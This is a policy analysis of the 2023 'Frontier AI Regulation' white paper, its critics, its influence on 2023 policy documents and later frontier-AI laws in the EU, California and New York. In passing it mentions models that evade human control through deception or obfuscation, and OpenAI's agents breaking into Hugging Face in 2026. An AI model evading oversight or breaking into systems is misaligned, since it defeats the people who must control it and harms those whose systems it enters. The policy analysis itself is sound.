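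A registry also needs someone to enforce it. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a public database, with possible fines of thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. The worry about the number of models, at least, hardly applies to the white paper, because its suggested compute exemption would probably have covered every model then in existence.

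Guha and colleagues think it would be hard to decide what a model must do to get a licence. A crash test imitates the accidents that cars have, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer applies for a licence. The regulator would also have to decide which updates require a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to address this for medical devices that use AI by letting companies get a plan of limited changes approved in advance.

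Slow reviews may be harder to fix. In 2018, the FDA took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application. By 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the leading models, so a review that long could end after a comparable model was already free to download.

Auditing lacks agreed standards and independent auditors. New York City twice delayed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software because so many people asked what the audits had to cover. Even in an established field, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Companies can also control their auditors. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software and had lobbied for the New York law, framed the questions for an audit it described as neutral.

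Guha and colleagues still think outside audits can work if auditors don't depend on the companies they audit. They suggest an oversight body like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. They also want companies to report accidents and other harmful events so the government learns about new risks. They advise against a single new AI agency, since at least eight existing agencies have relevant powers.

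Much of this is close to what the white paper recommends. The two groups differ more over the future of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues expect it to become more justified as models grow more dangerous, while Guha and colleagues expect it to become harder to enforce as smaller models catch up. Both could be right, in which case governments would find licensing harder to enforce as their need for it grew.

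### Is an AI model enough like a drug?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether the drug approval system could work for frontier AI. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA. The two cite the white paper but address FDA-style licensing in general, which had many other supporters. Two of those supporters, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, discussed their own report on it for Tech Policy Press, also under the title *An FDA for AI?*.

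Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing and a veto. The regulator decides what tests a company must run and uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. The veto gives the company a reason to test more. A drug company also earns most of its profit from its newest products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI companies release new models often, so this incentive might work on them too.

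The system depends on conditions that took decades to develop. This table summarises the comparison.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | A particular molecule | A model that people can fine-tune, update and build into other systems |
| It can identify the companies | Patents and applications reveal them | A few leading developers are well known, but smaller ones may join them |
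| Tests can measure the risks | Researchers have long experience of harms such as liver damage | Some harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
| The regulator can see the testing | Companies register trials, and outside experts help to design them | Companies guard their results and keep uneven records |
| Secret development is difficult | Insurers and drug enforcement agencies help to expose it | Large training runs may be visible to data centres, but small ones may not be |

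A shortage of data is only part of the problem of measuring risks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a hurricane because there have been many. With frontier AI, regulators may be able to identify a possible disaster but not estimate its probability, or may fail to identify it at all. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake, in which officials choose the strictest possible rule because someone can imagine the end of the world.

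A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf, where it is unlikely to hurt anyone, but someone can steal an unreleased AI model and use it. This difference strengthens the white paper's case. Carpenter and Ezell say it raises the question of whether companies should need approval for some kinds of development, before they deploy anything.

They say that their analysis is not "an impossibility result". The conditions may not hold yet, and policy could help create them. Drug regulation doesn't meet its own ideal either. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

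The best reply to the feasibility objection is that regulation can produce the knowledge it needs. In the introduction to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cite Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project. Kapczynski argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, regulators shouldn't wait for good tests before requiring approval, because companies have too little reason to develop the tests until approval is required.

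Carpenter and Ezell's history supports only part of this. Drug regulation developed alongside pharmacology, and cancer researchers outside the FDA contributed a lot to its system of phased trials. A veto can make companies pay for research, but it doesn't guarantee the research will succeed. If nobody can work out how to test whether a highly capable model is under control, the regulator has to either refuse every application or approve some without good evidence.

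*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes a scheme for approving frontier AI and points to the success of the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has since complained about vetting without clear standards. It says that the White House's vetting delayed one OpenAI model and that safety concerns kept Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, yet "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Cato opposes such vetting anyway, but the white paper anticipated this complaint when it called for good tests to come before the strongest powers.

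### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in June 2023, a month before the white paper, in response to wider calls for licensing. They argued that licences would not stop powerful models from spreading, because training them was getting cheaper, but would leave the legal market to a few companies. They said those companies would then be well placed to influence their regulators.

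Academics also worried about many companies relying on the same model. A job applicant whom one employer's software misjudges can apply elsewhere, but if all the employers use the same model, the applicant may meet the same mistake everywhere. A security flaw in that model could also affect every product that depends on it.

Guha and colleagues add evidence from other licensed fields. For instance, states where doctors' groups lobby more are more likely to license health-care occupations, which suggests that licensing sometimes serves existing licence holders. They also cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million. That figure includes research and development that a company would partly have to do anyway, so it is weaker evidence against licensing than it first appears.

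Anderljung and colleagues list regulatory capture among the dangers of their own proposal. To guard against it, they suggest in a footnote that governments could involve many interest groups in writing the rules, rely on independent experts and reassess the rules regularly. Governments could also move officials between roles and require a cooling-off period before former regulators work for a company they had regulated. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidising smaller developers' compliance costs, and they want detailed advice from academics and civil society before governments implement any of the proposals.

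"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise, and says the people who design the regulation should actively combat this. In September 2023, Anton Korinek, a co-author, published a separate Brookings Institution paper with Jai Vipra on how foundation models might concentrate the market.

These safeguards are sensible but leave gaps. The cooling-off period applies to people who leave the regulator for industry, but not to people who join it from industry. A new agency would probably need to hire many people from industry, because people with experience of frontier models are scarce and mostly work for the companies. Guha and colleagues cite a figure showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. Barring recruits from industry would make the agency more independent but less expert, and the white paper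 identifies a lack of expertise as another route to capture.

The agency might also come to prefer a concentrated industry even if no one lobbied it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best where there are few firms to watch. Every new developer would make the agency's job harder, so officials could have an honest reason to be comfortable with a few large companies. Subsidies would help newcomers with the cost of compliance, but they wouldn't change that incentive.

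The proposal is easier to defend against the objection about uniformity, although "Frontier AI Regulation" doesn't make this argument. Screening job applications doesn't require a frontier model, so if the rules exempted less capable models, employers could still choose among many of them. Uniformity would remain a risk for products that need the most capable models, but very few companies can afford to build those models even without licensing.

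### The case for resilience

By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had developed their scepticism into a general view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, and argue that keeping control of it doesn't require drastic policies.

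They separate inventing new AI methods from building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, when factory owners had learned to redesign their buildings and production around it.

High-stakes uses spread even more slowly, because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators already supervise many of them. The health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

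Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks come far more from deployment than from development. They would regulate dangerous new uses as they appear, just as American authorities introduced trading curbs after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. To deal with catastrophes, they would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, than try to stop capabilities from spreading. They warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, in which case problems such as inequality would be more likely.

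This challenges the white paper's premises, although the essay sets out a worldview rather than replying to any one proposal. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 give that challenge some support, since Britain's cyber-defence agency judged that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. But slow adoption is reassuring mainly about careful, law-abiding users. A criminal can try a new tool the day it comes out, without waiting years for evidence that it is safe, as a hospital might. The break-in at Hugging Face also came before any customer had adopted the agents involved.

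Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as "the median outcome" and can't be certain of it. Someone could accept their forecast and still want protection against worse possibilities, just as a homeowner who doesn't expect a fire may buy insurance. It is harder to judge whether a particular protection is worth the harm it does. If licensing mainly entrenched a few companies, as they fear, it would do a lot of harm to guard against an unlikely event. Reporting duties and outside tests would do much less harm and would also reduce uncertainty, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider an important policy goal in its own right.

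### Whose idea of safety?

A week after the white paper, the journal *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who had led the White House's science office. They wrote that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They thought the field's technical agenda was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it.

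Lazar and Nelson's criticism was aimed at a field of research and the people setting its priorities, not at licensing. Other critics in 2023 made the related argument that talk of future catastrophes was drawing attention away from present harms such as biased software and surveillance.

The white paper's executive summary answers that charge by saying that "risks posed by current AI systems should be urgently addressed" and that frontier regulation should "complement and bolster" that work. Its authors also admitted that their proposal would leave many risks unaddressed.

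Some of "Frontier AI Regulation" is close to what Lazar and Nelson wanted. It says that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough, and that regulation must track how those capabilities interact with "wider systems of institutions and incentives". Where a safety test involves difficult tradeoffs, the authors want a decision-making process with a legitimate source of authority. But they don't say what that process should be, which is much of what the critics were asking about.

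Even if two policies complement each other, they compete for time and staff. A legislature that spends a year on frontier models has less time to regulate hiring software, and an agency with ten AI experts has to decide what they work on. It is hard to tell how far frontier models crowded out other issues, because nobody knows what legislators would have done otherwise.

Guha and colleagues make the objection more concrete, arguing that rules against future harms can get in the way of work on present ones. Restrictions on open models, for example, could hamper the outside researchers who use them to find and reduce bias. The white paper's exemption for smaller models would limit this conflict but not remove it, since researchers also need to study the models that most people use.

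The critics have a strong case about who had a say. Under the white paper's proposal, consumer representatives would help write the standards, but a group that included no civil-rights or consumer organisation had already chosen which dangers the standards should address. People harmed by an unfair benefits system might have chosen different ones.

Not everyone concerned about present harms opposes licensing. West and Kak of the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of large technology companies' power, see advantages in requiring approval before a product reaches the market. They argue that rich companies can budget for fines as a routine expense, whereas a company that needs approval to sell anything has a strong reason to comply. The institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* includes the white paper's passage on licensing among the arguments it collects.

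Some legal scholars supported the white paper's more basic claim that rules on particular uses of AI are insufficient. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argued that governments should regulate the technology itself, including its development, as well as its applications. They based their case on both existing harms and possible catastrophes, so a legislator could accept it without deciding which mattered more.

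## Did the paper shape the policy documents of 2023?

At least one government document of 2023 cites the July paper, and President Biden's executive order on AI contains a phrase almost identical to one of the paper's examples. Most of the other resemblances can be explained more simply, because companies, senators and the British government were already working on similar ideas when the paper appeared, sometimes with help from people who also worked on the paper.

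### How can anyone tell?

A citation is the clearest sign that a document's writers knew the July paper, though they may have cited it for a minor point. Many official texts, such as executive orders and press statements, normally leave out their sources, so a missing citation there is only weak evidence that the writers didn't know the paper. It is stronger evidence in a document that cites hundreds of other works.

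Unusual wording or numbers shared by two documents can reveal unacknowledged borrowing. Two documents may both recommend testing models before release without either having influenced the other, but they are less likely to share an odd phrase, or the same examples in the same order, by chance.

Sometimes one of the paper's authors helped with the later document. That person could have brought the paper's ideas into it, but might have contributed the same ideas without having written the paper. Testimony from people involved in the drafting would be better evidence, although authors have a reason to remember their own work as important.

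Any resemblance might also come from an earlier source that both documents used. This is a real possibility here, because the authors or their colleagues also promoted similar ideas in two submissions to governments.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), where the lead author Jess Whittlestone worked, responded to the British government's consultation on AI regulation with *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology). CLTR described risks from dangerous capabilities that emerge during development, from proliferation and from unsafe deployment, much like the July paper's three problems. It wanted the government to see more of what developers do, define best practices and enforce them, much like the paper's three building blocks. It also recommended "laying the groundwork for frontier model regulation". The consultation closed on 21 June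 2023, so the department probably had this evidence two weeks before the July paper came out.

Tim Fist, another author, made a similar case to the White House science office. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) wrote that frontier models develop unpredictably, are hard to make safe and spread quickly. They suggested using training compute to identify these models, and wanted Congress to create a regulator for them. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, posted the response on 20 July. An official who later used one of these ideas could have taken it from this response rather than from "Frontier AI Regulation".

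### What did the companies promise in July?

On 21 July 2023, fifteen days after the paper appeared, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, and develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated material.

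The promises on testing, information and security resemble standards in the July paper, and three of the seven companies employed some of its authors. But the published paper is unlikely to be the source of the promises. Vice President Kamala Harris had already met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May. The fifteen days after the paper was published would also have been very little time to write new promises and get seven companies to accept them. Company staff had seen drafts, so the paper could have had some influence before publication. The paper and the commitments more likely both reflect what people at these companies were already discussing.

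The commitments on particular models applied only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of models at that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore tell whether the commitments covered a new model by comparing its power with that of existing models, without deciding whether it might be dangerous.

Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Their founding statement defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Three of the four companies employed people who had co-written the July paper, so some of their staff certainly knew its definition, but the Forum's definition does not mention danger. Perhaps the companies did not want membership to imply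 that their models were dangerous.

### Did the senators get licensing from the paper?

In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for an American AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. The framework is close to the most controversial option in the July paper.

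However, the senators went further than the paper. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, whereas Anderljung and colleagues did not urge licences for the systems of 2023. The framework also covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which the paper's definition of frontier AI excludes.

Blumenthal and Hawley also had an obvious earlier source, the 16 May hearing at which Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the subcommittee they led. "Frontier AI Regulation" treats licensing as an idea already in circulation. It cites the hearing in a footnote that also quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, as saying "I think we need a licensing regime". The paper may have made the senators' idea look more respectable, but their framework is easy to explain without it.

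### What did Britain borrow for the Bletchley summit?

The UK government published several papers in the week before the international AI Safety Summit, which it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The best evidence of the paper's influence is in one of them, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which lists nine practices for companies to consider. The government meant it to help readers judge the safety policies it had asked leading companies to publish before the summit.

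The government cites the July paper in a chapter on training data, to support the point that some data may make a model's dangerous capabilities worse. That is a side issue in the paper. The chapters on assessing risks, testing models and sharing information are much closer to the paper's main proposals but don't cite it.

Those chapters do share some of its vocabulary. Both documents tell developers to test for "dangerous capabilities" and "controllability", and the British government notes that others call the second "alignment" or "steerability". The government defines dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause significant harm through "intentional misuse or accident", and the July paper uses the same four words about the harms frontier models could cause. But Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, whom the July paper cites, had already written about both misuse and accidents in 2019.

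The British government warns that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if someone steals it, if it leaks or if the company uses it internally. Anderljung and colleagues give nearly the same reasons for considering development licences. Both also want companies to test earlier models before training a new one, give outside examiners enough time and access, and be ready to withdraw a model after release. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended some of these measures in May.

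The UK government thanks GovAI and CLTR for contributions that could include commenting on drafts or suggesting practices. It doesn't say who at either organisation helped, or with what. Together, the two organisations employed five of the July paper's authors, including three of its six lead authors. The government also thanks RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several other organisations, so GovAI and CLTR were two of many contributors.

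Six of the government's nine processes have a more direct source than "Frontier AI Regulation". The government says leading companies had committed to them in July, and they include watermarks and research on AI's risks. The most ambitious of the other three is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it will need at each level, and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. This has something in common with the four risk levels in "Frontier AI Regulation", but it is closer to the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023.

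The British government's guidance also left out licences and fines, the part of the July paper that mattered most to the paper's critics. The government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". The July paper probably helped to shape this guidance, but as one source among several, and only on what companies should do.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, shows much less sign of the July paper. None of its 279 notes cites the paper. This omission is more significant than it would be in an executive order, because *Frontier AI* does cite research, including other work by several of the July paper's authors, such as Korinek and Vipra's paper on market concentration.

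The arguments still overlap. The UK government and "Frontier AI Regulation" both explain that users often find abilities that developers missed, that better prompts and tools can improve a finished model, and that nobody can reliably forecast which new skills a larger model will gain. But the British writers cite the research behind these claims directly, such as Jason Wei and colleagues on emergent abilities and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues' reply. Anderljung and colleagues cite the same studies, so both groups may simply have read the same literature.

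Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July paper, sat on the panel that reviewed the discussion paper, as did Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of licensing. The panel only gave comments, and the government said the final version did not represent the panel members' views.

Some of the summit's groundwork also began before July. Officials consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). They could have read the July paper halfway through, but it can't have prompted the consultation.

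The strongest claim for the paper's influence on the summit comes from the law firm Bristows, which wrote in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023) that "much of the Summit's focus draws on" the July paper. The firm gives no source, and nothing suggests that it took part in the planning, so this is an outsider's inference from the resemblance between the paper and the summit. The inference is reasonable because the summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control, which are also the paper's main subjects, but Shevlane and colleagues had already dealt with both in May.

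### Did the authors introduce the word "frontier"?

Two of the authors, Anderljung and Korinek, have claimed credit for the term itself, writing in Lawfare in January 2024 that in the July paper "we introduced the term 'frontier' AI models". If they meant that nobody had used it before, they were wrong. Their own paper has a footnote referring readers, for comparison, to the definition of "frontier AI" in Shevlane and colleagues' paper of May 2023.

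Anthropic had used the word even earlier, in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), which said that a major reason the company existed was to do safety research on "frontier" AI systems. There may be older examples, because scientists have long talked about the frontier of a field, and "frontier model" is a small extension of that usage.

Anderljung and Korinek can defend a narrower claim. Their sentence goes on to describe models that both have frontier capabilities and are possibly dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The July paper does appear to have added danger to the definition, but official documents mostly didn't adopt that meaning.

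| Source | What makes a general-purpose model "frontier" | Does the term cover narrow models? |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | It is close to or beyond the most capable existing models, and differs from them in scale, design or abilities | Not addressed in the definition |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | It is highly capable and could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety | No |
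| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | It exceeds the most advanced existing models | No |
| British summit papers, October 2023 | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day | Yes, if they could cause harm |

The British definition covers "highly capable" general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. Apart from "highly capable", which is also in the July paper, this is almost the Forum's definition, so if the British government copied anyone's, it was probably the companies'. The main change is that a model now qualifies if it matches the most advanced models, whereas the Forum required it to exceed them.

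A definition based on danger gives a reason to regulate the models it covers, while one based on the state of the art only identifies them. So a government could host a summit on the most advanced models without first agreeing that any of them might be dangerous enough to need special rules.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and encouraged its developers to be more open about how they measure and reduce the risks. The declaration's definition of frontier AI follows the British one but adds narrow systems that could cause harm, such as a model built only for biology. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left such systems to other laws. Any influence of the July paper on the declaration therefore probably came through the British preparations,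 and the signatories did not adopt the paper's proposal for enforceable rules.

The July paper may still have helped to popularise the word "frontier", which was in its title. Within four months, the companies had used the word to name an industry body and Britain had organised a summit around it. But the companies named the body only twenty days after the paper came out, and at least two of them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already had staff using the word in print.

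### Did the executive order take 10^26 from the paper?

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities. "Frontier AI Regulation" had suggested the same threshold less than four months earlier, so the drafters may have taken it from there.

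The shared figure of 10^26 operations is, on its own, weak evidence that the paper shaped policy. Anderljung and colleagues chose it because it was probably more than any model had used, and they cited a public chart from Our World in Data. According to Anderljung and Korinek, the most powerful models at the end of 2023 had used roughly 10^25 operations. An official who wanted a round number just above what any existing model had used could have arrived at 10^26 independently from the same public data. A match on a less round number, such as 3 × 10^25, would have been much stronger evidence.

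The order also set thresholds that the July paper lacks. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Many of these models would be narrow. It also required reports on computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

The rule on clusters is closer to the submission by Fist and colleagues, which proposed identifying data centres that could perform a threshold amount of computing within a certain time and having the government track them. Others were proposing similar measures, so the similarity doesn't prove that the drafters used the submission, but it does show that an author could have influenced the order other than through the July paper.

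The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", its term for the models of greatest concern, is better evidence. The definition gives three examples of dangerous abilities, and the July paper gives four.

| July paper | Executive order |
|---|---|
| Lets a non-expert "design and synthesize" new biological or chemical weapons | Makes it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
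| Produces persuasive disinformation tailored to each person | No equivalent |
| Has unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities | Enables powerful offensive cyber operations |
| Evades human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evades human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The examples come in the same sequence, apart from the missing one, and the last is almost identical. Two groups of writers are unlikely to have separately come up with the clumsy phrase "through means of deception" and then both added "obfuscation". The simplest explanation is that someone who worked on the order used the July paper, or another text that borrowed from it.

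The authors are unlikely to have copied from Biden's order, although they last revised their paper on 7 November, a week after he signed it. On 31 October, Bristows described the paper's examples of weapons, disinformation and hacking in much the same terms as the final version uses. To copy the fourth example, the authors would have had to change it to match an order that was only days old.

The order's definition also describes a model "trained on broad data" that "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns from the data without people labelling each example. The July paper has very similar words in a footnote, but it is quoting the 2021 Stanford report that defined foundation models, so this resemblance alone shows nothing about the paper's influence.

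The borrowed example makes it more likely that the threshold also came from the July paper, since someone who used the paper's list of dangers could also have seen its suggested number. But different people may have drafted different parts of the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the drafting, and Matheny already wanted special rules for "tools above a certain size with a certain level of capability" in the passage that the July paper quotes. RAND could therefore have supplied the idea of a size threshold without the paper, or it could have brought the paper's wording to the White House.

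In their article, Anderljung and Korinek praise the order's reporting rules and take credit for the word "frontier". But they attribute the 10^26 threshold to the order and don't mention that they suggested it first. They may have been modest, or they may not have known where the drafters got it.

### How strong is the case for each document?

The evidence that "Frontier AI Regulation" influenced policy is strongest for the executive order's definition and the British menu of safety practices. For the other documents, the evidence shows mostly that the authors and the policymakers took part in the same policy discussions.

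| Document | Best evidence of a link | Other likely source | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 21 July | Similar practices; three of the seven companies employed authors | Talks between the White House and companies since May | The two share an origin |
| Frontier Model Forum statement, 26 July | Three of the four founders employed authors | Earlier use of "frontier" by Anthropic and by Shevlane and colleagues | The founders knew the paper but chose another definition |
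| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September | A licensing body for advanced models | The Senate hearing of 16 May | The paper made little difference |
| British *Emerging Processes*, October | A citation, shared terms, and help from two authors' organisations | The July commitments and Anthropic's policy | The paper had some direct influence |
| British *Frontier AI* discussion paper, October | One author reviewed it | The research that both papers cite | There is little sign of influence |
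| Executive order, 30 October | A nearly identical example of a dangerous ability; the same threshold | Public data on compute; RAND | The paper probably influenced the definition and may have influenced the threshold |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Concern about misuse and loss of control | The British definition and summit papers | Any influence was indirect |

Successive drafts of the executive order would help most with what remains uncertain, because they would show whether the 10^26 figure and the list of dangerous abilities entered the text together. If they did, the July paper is probably the source of both. The figure probably came from somewhere else if it was there before the list.

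## Which of its proposals have become law?

By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that require frontier developers to plan for severe risks and report serious incidents. None of them had enacted the licensing that made the July 2023 paper controversial. The White House came closest to licensing in June 2026, when it held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a licensing law.

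The table compares the paper's proposals with four texts. The EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice count as one. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. For New York's RAISE Act, the table uses the version that Governor Kathy Hochul and state legislators agreed on after the legislature first passed it.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
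|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Risk assessment | Required | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Company must publish its own framework and follow it | Much the same as SB 53 |
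| Outside scrutiny | Independent testing under the Code, with exceptions | Yearly audit | Company must disclose any use of outside testers | No compulsory audit |
| Incident reports | Required; the Code sets deadlines | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Protected | No new protection |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
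| Deployment licence | None, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | None, but no release at unreasonable risk | None | None |
| Development licence | None | None, but safeguards required before training | None | None |
| Open-weight models | Lose their exemptions if they pose systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Europe's rules for the largest models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As a first filter, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with less compute or change the threshold.

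A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so many will have to notify the Commission before training ends. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the registration that "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed in its abstract but did not explain.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act gives developers of models that pose systemic risk duties that resemble the paper's standards. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Openly released models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Act doesn't settle how a developer can keep reducing a model's risks once anyone can download and retrain it, which was Howard's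 best objection to the 2023 proposal.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise to write a safety framework. They also promise to let independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cohere, the four companies whose staff co-wrote the paper, signed the Code, as did Anthropic. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

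Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, which is the clearest link between the paper's authors and a legal regime. This doesn't show that the paper's text was the source. The drafters had to work from the Act, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

The Commission got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluations of models, restrictions on market access and fines, which could reach €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) adds that the Commission can demand documents and order a company to correct its practices, and that it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Together these come close to the "supervisory authority" of the 2023 paper, although companies don't need permission to enter the market.

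When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Act's reporting duties had applied for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Act is weakest on models that a company uses only internally, because its duties mostly depend on putting a model on the European market.

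The EU has postponed the part of the AI Act that deals with uses of AI. Rules for some high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). As a result, the Act, which began as a list of risky applications, is regulating the most capable models before it regulates most of those applications.

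### California's two attempts

SB 1047 was the most ambitious American bill on frontier AI to reach a governor. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and ensure that it could be shut down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, a concession to open-weight developers, who still opposed the bill.

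The bill did not require a licence. A company would have decided for itself whether a model was safe enough, and the state's attorney general could have sued if that decision was careless. Still, the company's duties would have begun before training, as "Frontier AI Regulation" had proposed.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. His objections combined the old argument for regulating use with the criticism of compute thresholds that Sara Hooker had published two months earlier.

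Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its leaders, had helped write both the registry proposal and the Stanford essay that doubted licensing. Rishi Bommasani, who is thanked in the 2023 paper, was a lead writer of the group's report. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment. Most of these ideas were in the 2023 paper, but by then they had also appeared in many other places.

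SB 53 followed most of that advice. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally. The European law largely leaves out this danger, which "Frontier AI Regulation" gave as a reason to consider development licences.

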